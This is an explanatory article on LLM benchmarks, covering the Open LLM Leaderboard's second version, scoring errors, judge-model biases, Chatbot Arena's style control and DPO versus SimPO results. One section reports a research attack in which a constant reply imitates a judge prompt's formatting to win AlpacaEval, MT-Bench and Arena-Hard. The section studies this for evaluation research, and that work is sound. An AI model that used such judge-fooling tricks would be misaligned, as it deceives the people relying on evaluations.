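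MMLU-Pro is a revised MMLU with ten options per question instead of four, which lowers the expected score from guessing from 25% to 10%. Experts reviewed the questions, and more of the questions require reasoning than in MMLU. According to a post that Fourrier endorsed on Hugging Face, Llama 3 70B scored 82.0 on MMLU and 55.4 on MMLU-Pro. But 56% of MMLU-Pro's questions come from MMLU, according to the same post, so a model that had memorised MMLU could still have some advantage.

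Experts with doctorates wrote GPQA's science questions in their own fields, and people from other fields struggle with them even with web access. Anyone who wants the questions must log in and accept conditions, which keeps out the bots that collect web pages for training data. Fourrier acknowledged that anyone with an account could still get the answers, so the restriction protects against accidental contamination but not cheating.

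For MuSR, a program generates problems of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries in which the model must identify the culprit. Few models did better than chance. Superficial fine-tuning is unlikely to help much with problems that require combining clues spread over a long text.

The MATH test uses only the 1,324 hardest problems from a collection of competition mathematics. A model has to produce the answer itself, so it can't benefit from learning to favour one of several fixed options, as Turdus may have done. However, the collection has a public training set, so developers could train models for this test as they had for GSM8K.

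IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as "no capital letters are allowed" or "your response must have three sections". A program can verify this without judging the content, and Fourrier compared the method to unit tests for code. Padding an answer does not raise the score unless the instruction asks for more text. However, developers can train models to follow this kind of instruction, and Hugging Face warned that the test favours chat models over base models.

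BBH, short for BIG-Bench Hard, has 23 tasks, including Boolean logic, sarcasm detection and recognising shapes from code. A developer would have to train for many unrelated tasks to raise the overall score. But the tasks had been public for some time, so developers could already have trained some models on them.

The new tests therefore made accidental overlap with training data less likely and narrow training less rewarding. But all of their questions were still published, so a developer could deliberately train on them.

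### Normalized scores

The old average treated a point on one test like a point on any other. That gave some models credit for guessing, since random answers earn about 50 on Winogrande, with its two options, and nothing on GSM8K. Version 2 sets the random score to 0 and a perfect score to 100:

$$\text{normalized score} = 100 \cdot \max\left(0,\; \frac{r - b}{100 - b}\right),$$

where $r$ is the raw score and $b$ is the score expected from random guessing.

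Take two invented models and two of the tests. GPQA has four options, so $b$ is 25, while for IFEval $b$ is 0.

| | GPQA, raw | IFEval, raw | Raw average | GPQA, normalized | IFEval, normalized | Normalized average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Model B | 28 | 74 | 51 | 4 | 74 | 39 |

B leads on raw scores, but its 28 on GPQA is barely better than guessing. A leads after normalization, because each raw point above chance on GPQA now counts for 1.33 points, while each point on IFEval still counts for one.

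The change also makes version 2 scores look misleadingly low next to version 1 scores. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct averaged 79.15 on version 1 in spring 2024, while the first leader on version 2 averaged 43.02. Much of this drop comes from harder questions, but part comes from the new scale.

### Votes and a chosen list

Hugging Face had evaluated about 7,400 models on version 1, in the order in which users submitted them. Some users sent many variants at once, and some high-ranking entries had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging. Fourrier estimated that a 7B model took two hours to evaluate on version 2 and a 70B model about 20, on hardware that would rent for around $100 an hour. By that estimate, evaluating a single 70B merge used about $2,000 worth of computing. The leaderboard ran on capacity that Hugging Face's researchers left idle, and any other job could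 displace it.

Version 2 therefore let logged-in users vote on which models to evaluate first. The maintainers also gave priority to a "maintainer's choice" list of models from large companies, start-ups, research collectives and well-regarded individuals. A near-copy of an existing merge now had to wait unless it attracted votes. The results table also gained columns for each entry's base model and "generation", which apparently counts the steps in the entry's lineage and runs from 0 to 10 in a copy of the table on Hugging Face. Users had asked for something like these columns in December 2023.

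None of this did much to stop models from winning by luck. By the earlier calculation for equally good models, cutting 1,000 entries to 100 would reduce the winner's expected excess by less than a quarter. The actual rate of evaluation fell far less than that. Version 2 had evaluated 3,751 models by February 2025, or nearly 500 a month, compared with perhaps 600 a month on version 1.

### The first ranking

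| Rank | Model |
|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2-72B-Instruct |
| 2 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
| 3 | Phi-3-medium-4k-instruct |
| 4 | Yi-1.5-34B-Chat |
| 5 | Command R+ |
| 6 | Smaug-72B |
| 7 | Qwen1.5-110B |
| 8 | Qwen1.5-110B-Chat |
| 9 | Phi-3-small-128k-instruct |
| 10 | Yi-1.5-9B-Chat |

Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct was well ahead of Llama 3 70B Instruct, which averaged 36.67. Some models moved as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. Latent Space's hosts thought the most likely reason for the big moves was that models had overfitted the old tests or had test questions in their training data.

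Contamination probably explains some of the falls, but a fall alone is poor evidence of it because Hugging Face had changed the questions, the scale and the testing software together. It had also added support for chat templates, which mark the speaker of each message in a chat model's prompt. When Fourrier's team varied only the layout of MMLU prompts, from the bare question to a lettered list of options, scores varied by up to 30 points.

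Hugging Face had started with models on the maintainers' list, and most community models still had to be submitted, so the absence of 7B merges from the top ten does not mean that they had failed the new tests.

Hugging Face named five models from the old top ten whose ranks stayed fairly stable on version 2: Qwen2-72B-Instruct, Llama 3 70B Instruct, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, Command R+ and Smaug-72B. Smaug's developers had trained it on preference pairs from the training sets of old leaderboard tests. Version 2 dropped two of those tests, ARC and HellaSwag, so Smaug's high rank can't have come only from training for the old tests. But Smaug was itself a fine-tune of a strong 72B model, which may explain most of its rank. Measuring what the preference training added would require comparing Smaug with that parent model on version 2.

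Comparing scores on old and new tests of the same skill is more informative than comparing overall ranks. MMLU scores correlated reasonably well with scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, so the old leaderboard seems to have measured knowledge fairly well. But the Marcoroni family had gained mostly on TruthfulQA, which had no successor in version 2, so the new leaderboard stopped rewarding those gains but could not show whether they were real.

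Some models with high GSM8K scores scored almost nothing on the new MATH test. They may have learned little beyond GSM8K's type of problem. But a small model that never trained on the test questions can also do well at school arithmetic and fail the hardest competition problems, so the gap is not strong evidence of contamination.

### Preference-tuned models climb again

Community fine-tunes soon took the top places on version 2. Their rise began with a model that needed no additional training. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, the developer dnhkng describes how he duplicated a block of seven middle layers in a version of Qwen2-72B. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers in order. If the block were layers 45 to 51, the new model would run those layers, run them again with the same weights, and then go on to layer 52. He called the method RYS, for "Repeat Your Self", and the resulting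 model took first place in mid-2024.

Like merging, this rearranges finished weights, but its results are harder to dismiss than those of the 2023 merges. Copying layers can't add test questions to a model. dnhkng chose which layers to copy using hard mathematics questions and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, so he wasn't just keeping the luckiest of hundreds of leaderboard submissions. The starting model could still have been contaminated, since someone else had fine-tuned it.

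MaziyarPanahi, the developer of the Calme models, then fine-tuned the enlarged model and took first place with calme-2.4-rys-78b. On the model's Hugging Face page, dnhkng noted that the top four models all used the RYS method at that point. In dnhkng's discussion thread *Rys loss*, MaziyarPanahi described the training as RLHF, and dnhkng remarked that its roughly 1,000 preference pairs were few enough to write by hand.

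The next step was another round of preference tuning. dfurman, in *CalmeRys 78B Orpo v0.1*, reported training MaziyarPanahi's model on 1,500 rows of a preference dataset from Labonne. The method was ORPO, a relative of DPO that combines supervised training with a penalty on rejected answers and needs no reference model. In October 2024 the new model was first, with these scores:

| IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro | Average |
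|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81.63 | 61.92 | 37.92 | 20.02 | 36.37 | 66.80 | 50.78 |

The average is almost 8 points above Qwen2-72B-Instruct's in June. The lineage also includes an earlier fine-tune and the duplicated layers, so the gain can't all be credited to preference tuning. Dividing it up would require comparing each model with its immediate parent. Under the new tests, leaderboard leaders were still coming from chains of small modifications.

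The models at the top of version 2 were larger. On version 1, hobbyists' 7B merges had scored close to much larger models. On version 2, a 7B DPO model called Matter averaged 8.9, well below a good 72B model, though one result proves little about other 7B models.

### Right answers marked wrong

When version 2 opened, Hugging Face reported that chat models sometimes scored far below their base models on MATH, a gap that turned out to be at least partly a scoring error. The maintainers had looked at the outputs and concluded that some chat fine-tuning damaged mathematical ability by making models "exceedingly verbose". That explanation would have counted against DPO, which can lengthen answers by itself.

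The Harness required every solution to end with "Final answer is [answer]. I hope it is correct." The solved examples in the prompt ended this way. A chat model that finished with "So it's 1/9" or put its result in a box, as many had learned to do, got no marks even when its answer was right.

In September 2024, SandInTheDunes asked in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* why the model had done so much worse in mathematics than its base version. A maintainer confirmed that the leaderboard had marked its correct answers wrong because they were in the wrong format, and that Llama 3.1's chat models had the same problem. The maintainer defended the rule, arguing that people often want a model to copy the format of an example, and that a model that can't may have been trained too rigidly on another format.

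Readers took the MATH column for a measure of mathematics, but this rule also penalized models for not following the answer format. That failing matters to someone who needs data in a fixed layout, but IFEval already tested whether models could follow instructions about format. A chat model could therefore lose points for the same habit on both tests, while a base model that copied the example could score higher despite being weaker at mathematics.

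Hugging Face eventually dropped the rule. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, published in February 2025, reports that the team re-marked all 3,751 models with a program that could find an answer in ordinary text and recognise 1/3 and 0.333333 as the same answer. Models gained 61 correct problems on average, or 4.66 points on MATH, which adds about 0.8 points to the overall average.

The gains were very uneven. Qwen models more than doubled their MATH scores and DeepSeek models almost tripled theirs, mainly because they put answers in boxes. Some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking, although the top four kept their places. In January, a developer who looked up a tuned Qwen model's MATH score could easily have concluded that tuning had ruined it.

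Verbosity may still have harmed some chat models. The new marking only shows that the 2024 scores were poor evidence of this, because correct answers in the wrong format had been marked wrong. This was the second time the leaderboard had marked down verbose models for how they wrote, after the colon problem in GSM8K.

### Retirement

The corrected ranking had been up for a month when burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face, on 14 March 2025, that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead". In the post, burtenshaw didn't cite a fault as the reason for the decision. He or she recommended a range of community-maintained leaderboards, with Chatbot Arena first, and described sharing the work as more sustainable than relying on a single company to evaluate every model.

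Fourrier had expected the tests to become outdated. When Latent Space's hosts asked in mid-2024 what would happen once MMLU-Pro was a year old, she answered, "And then we do Leaderboard v3." She thought a new version would be needed partly because of contamination and gaming, but largely because models would improve. Two months after the leaderboard was retired, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, similarly thought saturated benchmarks were making it harder to tell which model was best (Nolan, 2025, *It's getting harder to tell which company is winning the AI race*).

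Saturation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the October leader's GPQA score of 20.02 corresponds to only 40% correct answers. Perhaps the testing method became outdated sooner than the questions did. By early 2025 developers were releasing models that reason at length in writing before they answer, but in four of the six tests a model could not write anything.

One user, who claimed to have made the leaderboard's best Mistral 7B model, complained in a reply to burtenshaw that people who trained their own models now had nowhere to compare them with official figures. Despite its faults, the Open LLM Leaderboard had run the same tests on amateurs' merges as on Meta's models. The user distrusted the suggested replacements as showcases for the big providers and would have preferred new test questions every few months. Chatbot Arena was no substitute for such users. Labonne had found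 no way to enter Marcoro14 there a year earlier, and Fourrier had objected that its rankings could not be reproduced.

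## From late 2024: attacks on the corrected score and biases other than length

In 2024, many papers on new ways to train chat models reported scores only or mainly from judge models. AlpacaEval's length correction meant that longer answers raised scores much less than before. But in autumn 2024, researchers showed that a developer could still raise a model's score by tricking the judge outright or by exploiting its bias toward certain styles and formatting.

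### One reply to every question

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind MT-Bench, tested a "null model", a program that ignores the question and always returns the same text. It gave all 805 AlpacaEval instructions the same reply, which any human annotator would have rejected every time. The team also ran it on MT-Bench and on Arena-Hard, a 500-question benchmark where a judge model compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge for all three benchmarks.

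| Entry | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, LC | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reply, written by hand | 59.5 | 76.8 | 67.2 | 7.75 |
| Constant reply with an optimised opening | 76.9 | 86.5 | 83.0 | 9.55 |
| Best verified entry before October 2024 | 51.3 | 57.5 | 82.6 | 8.96 |

The constant reply beat the best verified entry on every benchmark, though only barely on Arena-Hard. One unverified community entry on AlpacaEval had an LC win rate of 78.5, 8 points below the constant reply.

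Replies that consisted of self-praise or an instruction to pick them had win rates below 1%. The successful reply worked because a judge model receives its instructions, the question and both answers as one text, separated only by formatting. The reply imitated that formatting, so GPT-4 Turbo failed to distinguish the real question and answers from the counterfeits. When the reply came second, the judge compared two identical counterfeit answers, and its bias towards the first answer decided the result. When the reply came first, it won by overwriting the other model's answer.

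To find the optimised opening, they tried random changes and kept the ones that raised the judge's preference for the reply. They ran this search on questions from UltraFeedback, so keeping AlpacaEval's questions secret would not have stopped them.

The length correction helped the cheat because the reply was short. The regression attributed part of the reply's losses to its length, which raised the handwritten version's score by 17 points. AlpacaEval's developers had added a penalty against truncated answers for a similar reason, but it did not prevent this.

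None of this suggests that the developers of the DPO models on AlpacaEval cheated. A submission that repeats the same text 805 times is easy to detect, but Zheng and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept and warn that someone could use a language model to write less obvious versions. A high LC win rate is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers are good until somebody reads them.

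### Style and correctness

A developer can benefit from a judge's biases without trying to cheat. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed Arena-Hard's prompt so that the judge gave a verdict on each of five criteria as well as an overall one. Most of the models they compared were fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B, and they repeated the test with four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The table shows how closely each criterion's scores followed the overall scores.

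| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The high correlation for style is weaker evidence against the judges than it looks, because the same judge gave all six verdicts, and a judge that scores an answer highly overall may also score it highly on every criterion. Correctness also has a high correlation, so the table alone doesn't show that the judges ignored correctness.

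A second experiment is more convincing because it changed the answers themselves. The researchers took the answers of their highest-scoring model, a Llama 3 8B fine-tune trained with DPO, and altered all of them in one way at a time. The model's score fell by 8% when they made the wording repetitive, and by 13% when they got one important fact wrong in each answer, for instance by changing "always" to "never". It fell by 63% when they compressed the answers, and by 96% when they made the tone irritating and sarcastic.

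Sarcasm was a larger change than the factual errors, because it affected whole answers and the errors affected only one statement in each. The judge in this test, GPT-4o mini, is a fairly weak model and may have missed many of the errors. But a benchmark still rewards wrong answers if its judge misses the errors, and most people would prefer a correct answer about their medication to a wrong one, even if the correct answer was rude.

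Feuer and colleagues also compared judged scores with tests that have answer keys. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of such tests. LiveBench and HELM had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. With only eight models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9.

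They then assembled 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety and ran them on three models before and after DPO. In one model, DPO more than doubled the score on Arena-Hard, a judged benchmark, from 18.0 to 40.8, while the knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. That model's safety score rose by 5.0 points and its instruction-following score by 1.9, which is less than the margin of error. For the other two models, Arena-Hard rose by 8.1 and 4.6 points, knowledge fell by 1.0 and 1.8, and safety and instruction following changed by no more than 2 points.

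### Bold type, lists and emojis

Some stylistic features are easy to isolate. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took answers that contained a feature such as bold type and paired each with a copy that had only that feature removed. They made 200 pairs for each feature. An unbiased judge would prefer the version with the feature about half the time.

The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo and three other models did so. FsfairX is a reward model, and OffsetBias is a version of it that other researchers retrained to reduce several known biases. For Zephyr, a DPO model, the preference comes from its implicit reward.

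| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | FsfairX | OffsetBias | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 89.5 | 95.5 | 77.5 | 37.5 |
| Lists | 75.8 | 68.5 | 84.0 | 50.0 |
| Emojis | 86.8 | 15.0 | 28.0 | 26.5 |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5 | 28.5 | 38.0 | 72.0 |
| Links | 87.3 | 64.5 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured answers with bold type, lists, exclamation marks, emojis and links. Chatbot Arena voters also tended to prefer answers with bold type, lists and exclamation marks, though usually less strongly than GPT-4 did, but they did not favour emojis or links.

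Retraining FsfairX against other biases strengthened its preference for lists, so correcting a model for one bias can leave another untouched or make it worse. AlpacaEval's correction has the same limit because it adjusts only for length.

Zephyr shows that DPO does not automatically produce a preference for formatting. Its training data, UltraFeedback, contained little of that preference. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 rated the answers separately for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, rather than simply picking the one it preferred.

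But very little biased data is enough to change this. The researchers trained a reward model on UltraFeedback pairs after removing every answer with a list, and it preferred lists 51% of the time. Adding pairs that favoured lists raised this to 71.5% when they made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. With 0.7% of pairs favouring bold type, the preference for bold rose from 57.5% to 88%.

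They next ran DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using the model's own answers, ranked by these reward models. The model already used a lot of bold type and lists, and DPO made it use more, even when the reward model was trained on the filtered data. Repeated rounds of DPO increased the formatting further, much as they had lengthened answers in other experiments. A model learns to add formatting far more quickly than it learns a subject such as chemistry, so any reward for formatting tends to have an effect early in training.

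### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's operators faced the same problem with human voters. Users had been asking why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users' own experience suggested. *Does style matter?*, published in August 2024 by LMSYS, the group that ran the Arena, introduced a correction called style control.

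The Arena's ratings come from a Bradley-Terry model, which DPO also uses. Style control adds four terms to the difference between two models' ratings:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k z_k\right).$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two models' ratings, and each $z_k$ measures how much the two answers differ in one feature: length in tokens, number of headers, number of bold passages or number of lists. The coefficient $\gamma_k$ is the estimated effect of that feature on voters. The regression estimates all the ratings and coefficients together, and the corrected ranking uses only the ratings.

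AlpacaEval's correction, like LMSYS's, is a logistic regression with a length term, but the two measure length differently. LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length before normalizing it. The division gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, whereas AlpacaEval's formula treats both gaps the same.

The other main difference is that AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, while the Arena estimates one for all models. A single coefficient can't allow for a model whose long answers really are better. But it is estimated from far more data, and a developer can hardly change it by cutting short one entry's answers, as in the truncation exploit.

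Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual after normalizing, a model whose answer was one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes against an equally good model. One standard deviation more lists would win it only about 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

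These are some of the changes in the overall ranking, where models can share a rank:

| Model | Uncorrected rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, version of November 2023 | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

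Claude 3 Opus had also risen under AlpacaEval's correction. That correction uses GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts and this one uses human votes, so it is more likely that style had been holding the model back. In the human votes, correcting for length alone raised its rank by two places and correcting for formatting alone raised it by eight, which suggests that AlpacaEval's correction had missed part of its disadvantage.

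On the Arena's hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2nd to a tie for 1st, and Llama 3.1 405B from 4th to 3rd, while GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

LMSYS acknowledged that the regression, like AlpacaEval's, may count some real quality as style, for instance when step-by-step reasoning makes an answer both longer and more accurate. Randomized trials would avoid this problem, and LMSYS hoped to run them.

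The correction also covers only the features its developers thought to include. When newer models began to sound more emotional, the operators expanded the list in 2025. According to LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, they added the number of emojis and a five-step sentiment scale from very negative to very positive.

### Human votes as a target

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models. Llama 4 Maverick appeared to rank very high on Chatbot Arena, but the Arena had tested an experimental version, not the one people could download. In an 8 April statement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the Arena's operators described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of its contests, added the downloadable version to the Arena and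 promised to change their policies.

RLHF and DPO are meant to train chat models to please people, so Meta's tuning was not unusual. Its mistake was to let readers take the ranking as evidence about a different model. The episode also shows that a developer can tune a model for the Arena's voters, much as others had tuned for GPT-4, which makes the Arena less useful as a human standard for checking judge models.

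Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that such tuning could involve a lot of private testing. Developers could try several variants and publish only the best. The researchers studied 2 million contests between January 2024 and April 2025 and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competed on the Arena, and they disclosed that their experience there had prompted the study.

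LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected many of the claims. LMArena, which ran the Arena by then, said that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It calculated that picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 Elo points, which raises an expected win rate from 50% to 51.6%. It said this advantage disappears as users cast new votes.

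The figure is plausible. By the earlier formula for the best of many equally good models, the best of 50 would gain about 11 points from luck alone if each rating had a standard error of 5. But if the variants differ in tone, length or formatting, the developer can also find out which one voters like best, and that variant will keep its advantage however many new votes come in. LMArena counts any such lasting gain as a real improvement in the model. That is reasonable if voters' preferences match what users need. Feuer and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they match, at least for judge models, which have similar preferences.

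The two sides also disagreed about how much of the Arena's data went to open models, mostly because they counted different things. LMArena gave a share of 40.9% and objected to a figure of 8.8%. Singh and colleagues estimate 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with open weights, or 38.6% in total. They estimate that Google and OpenAI received about 20% each. Companies can train on that data, and in the paper's experiment, a larger share of Arena data in training raised a model's Arena-Hard win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena correctly pointed out that a judge model scores Arena-Hard, so this doesn't show that the model's win rate in human votes would rise as much.

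Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that the Arena's first replies avoided the issue of companies picking their best variant. He wanted the leaderboard to list how many variants a company had tested and the other variants' scores. LMArena promised less. It would mark a released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

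### Judge models in 2025 and 2026

Length bias has probably shrunk in some judge models since 2023, but not in all, and the most optimistic measurement is hard to trust. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They measured length bias on MT-Bench as the correlation between the difference in length between two answers and the judge's verdict. The correlation was at most about 0.01 for every judge, and they concluded that length bias had become a much smaller practical problem.

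*Judging the Judges*, which tested pairs with added filler, included five of the same models. The table shows its results next to Norman and colleagues' correlations. The paper's scores are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other, so 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Length correlation on MT-Bench | Preference for formatted text |
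|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.001 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.003 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.001 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 | 0.68 |

Llama 3.3 70B has the strongest preference for padding in the second column but almost the lowest correlation in the third, so we can learn little from the correlation about how a judge treats filler. The correlation is also strangely low. Human experts tended to prefer longer answers, and these judges agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the MT-Bench comparisons without ties, so we would expect some correlation even from an unbiased judge.

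Norman and colleagues caution that they used a single prompt and switched off the models' reasoning. They also included no judge from 2023, so their comparison with that period relies on studies that measured the bias differently.

The padding scores also have weaknesses, because they come from only 50 pairs and *Judging the Judges* lists among its main claims that all five judges prefer concise answers, which contradicts its revised figures. Still, adding filler to an answer and checking whether the verdict changes tests length bias more directly than a correlation across answers that differ in many ways.

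In the same paper, every judge but Llama had a stronger preference for formatting than for padding. The formatted and plain versions had the same content. Two people compared 30 of the pairs and preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it in 73% to 97% of those pairs. The human figure is rough because there were so few pairs, but the gap between the people and these four judges is probably too large to be chance. AlpacaEval's length correction would not correct for the preference for formatting.

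People also like long answers, so a judge's preference for length matters most where it exceeds theirs. In a test of spoken dialogues, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found a 17.3% preference for longer replies among judge models and 12.9% among people. The difference is modest, but a developer who trains against a judge can exploit the judge's whole preference.

The newest measurements suggest that the choice of judge matters a great deal. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested seven language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and eight typed decision models for nine known biases. A typed decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, which makes it about 37 times cheaper than the language models of 2026. For each test, the researchers changed one thing about the prompt or an answer, such as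 padding or tone, and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same prompt twice.

The 2026 language models hardly ever changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, so they seem to have largely lost the sensitivity to order that had helped the constant reply to win. The eight typed decision models were more biased. All of them were sensitive to the order of the answers, but emotional tone affected them most. When the researchers rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

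## 2024 to 2026: how large DPO's gains are when length and data are controlled

A DPO model's AlpacaEval score depends on its starting model, preference data, training settings and answer length, as well as on DPO. Researchers have to hold the other factors fixed to isolate DPO's contribution. Meng and colleagues did much of this in May 2024, when they introduced SimPO, the variant that needs no reference model.

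### The same starting models

"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" compares DPO with SimPO and seven other methods in four set-ups. The two "Base" set-ups began with SFT on Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, followed by preference training on UltraFeedback. The two "Instruct" set-ups started from the chat models that Mistral AI and Meta had released. Each chat model wrote five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and the answers that PairRM scored highest and lowest became the preference pair.

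| Starting model | Training | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | SFT | 6.2 | 8.4 | 914 |
| | DPO | 12.5 | 15.1 | 1,477 |
| | Length-regularized DPO | 12.8 | 17.4 | 1,335 |
| | SimPO | 20.8 | 21.5 | 1,868 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | none | 14.7 | 17.1 | 1,676 |
| | DPO | 24.9 | 26.8 | 1,808 |
| | Length-regularized DPO | 24.5 | 27.3 | 1,784 |
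| | SimPO | 34.8 | 32.1 | 2,193 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | SFT | 4.6 | 6.2 | 1,082 |
| | DPO | 15.5 | 18.2 | 1,585 |
| | Length-regularized DPO | 14.4 | 17.6 | 1,529 |
| | SimPO | 20.3 | 22.0 | 1,795 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | none | 25.3 | 26.0 | 1,920 |
| | DPO | 37.9 | 40.3 | 1,883 |
| | Length-regularized DPO | 37.8 | 41.1 | 1,854 |
| | SimPO | 40.5 | 44.7 | 1,825 |

DPO raised the raw win rate by 6 to 13 points and the length-controlled (LC) win rate by 7 to 14, so correcting for length did not shrink the gain. The clearest case is Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose LC win rate rose by 14 points while its answers became slightly shorter. Something other than length must explain why GPT-4 Turbo chose those answers more often. In the Base set-ups, answers grew by about half or more, so the result depends more on how well the correction works.

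Length mattered more for SimPO's lead over DPO. On Mistral Instruct, the lead was 9.9 points on raw win rate but only 5.3 on length-controlled (LC) win rate. In Meng and colleagues' table, SimPO's LC win rate is lower than its raw win rate for Mistral Instruct, the one case where its answers were longer than the baseline's. They nevertheless describe the LC rate as consistently higher and use this to argue that SimPO hardly exploits length.

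Correcting for length also changed how the methods ranked. On Mistral Instruct, answers from CPO, a variant with an added SFT loss, averaged 3,245 characters. CPO beat DPO on raw win rate (28.8 against 24.9) but lost to it on LC win rate (23.8 against 26.8).

Of the eight alternatives, only SimPO and length-regularized DPO ever had a higher LC win rate than DPO. Meng and colleagues say that many variants show no advantage over standard DPO, and suspect that earlier papers had not tuned their baselines carefully enough. Their own search may have favoured SimPO a little. They list 12 combinations of SimPO's two constants but only three values of DPO's $\beta$, each to be tried with four learning rates. If they tried every combination, they tested 48 settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO. The extra tries would add less than a point by luck alone, but a wider search can also find settings that really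 are better.

Better preference data improved results more than switching from DPO to SimPO did. When Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama 3 Instruct pairs with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model than PairRM, DPO's LC win rate rose 7.9 points, from 40.3 to 48.2. With the old PairRM labels, switching to SimPO had added 4.4 points. With the new labels, both methods had a raw win rate of 47.5, and SimPO led only on LC win rate, where its shorter answers helped.

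The data also determined whether length normalization was any use. It raised DPO's LC win rate from 15.1 to 21.0 on Mistral Base, almost level with SimPO, but lowered it from 26.8 to 21.7 on Mistral Instruct. Meng and colleagues explain that chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths in the Instruct data, whereas the Base data had a strong length bias. (Other researchers measured almost no average difference in length in UltraFeedback, so the bias may depend on how one picks the rejected answer.)

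### High LC scores outside AlpacaEval

SimPO made the LC win rate the main score that later methods tried to improve. In September 2024, Meng and colleagues reported an LC win rate of 72.4 for a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B trained with SimPO, against 51.1 for Gemma itself and 55.0 for GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version. Later papers on DPO often used the LC win rate and Arena-Hard. For example, *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used both to test ways of choosing training prompts.

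The SimPO version of Gemma, a 9B model, beat GPT-4 Turbo by 17 points in LC win rate, a suspiciously large margin for its size. Meng and colleagues entered it in Chatbot Arena to see how people would rate it. It ranked 25th, up from 36th for the original Gemma, and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Voters preferred the tuned model, but the LC win rate greatly exaggerated its standing. Claude 3 Opus, with an LC win rate of about 40, had ranked 16th in the Arena the month before.

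The Arena result is not direct evidence about DPO, because the DPO version of Gemma was not entered. On AlpacaEval, that version had a length-controlled win rate of 67.8%, and its gain was more than three quarters as large as SimPO's.

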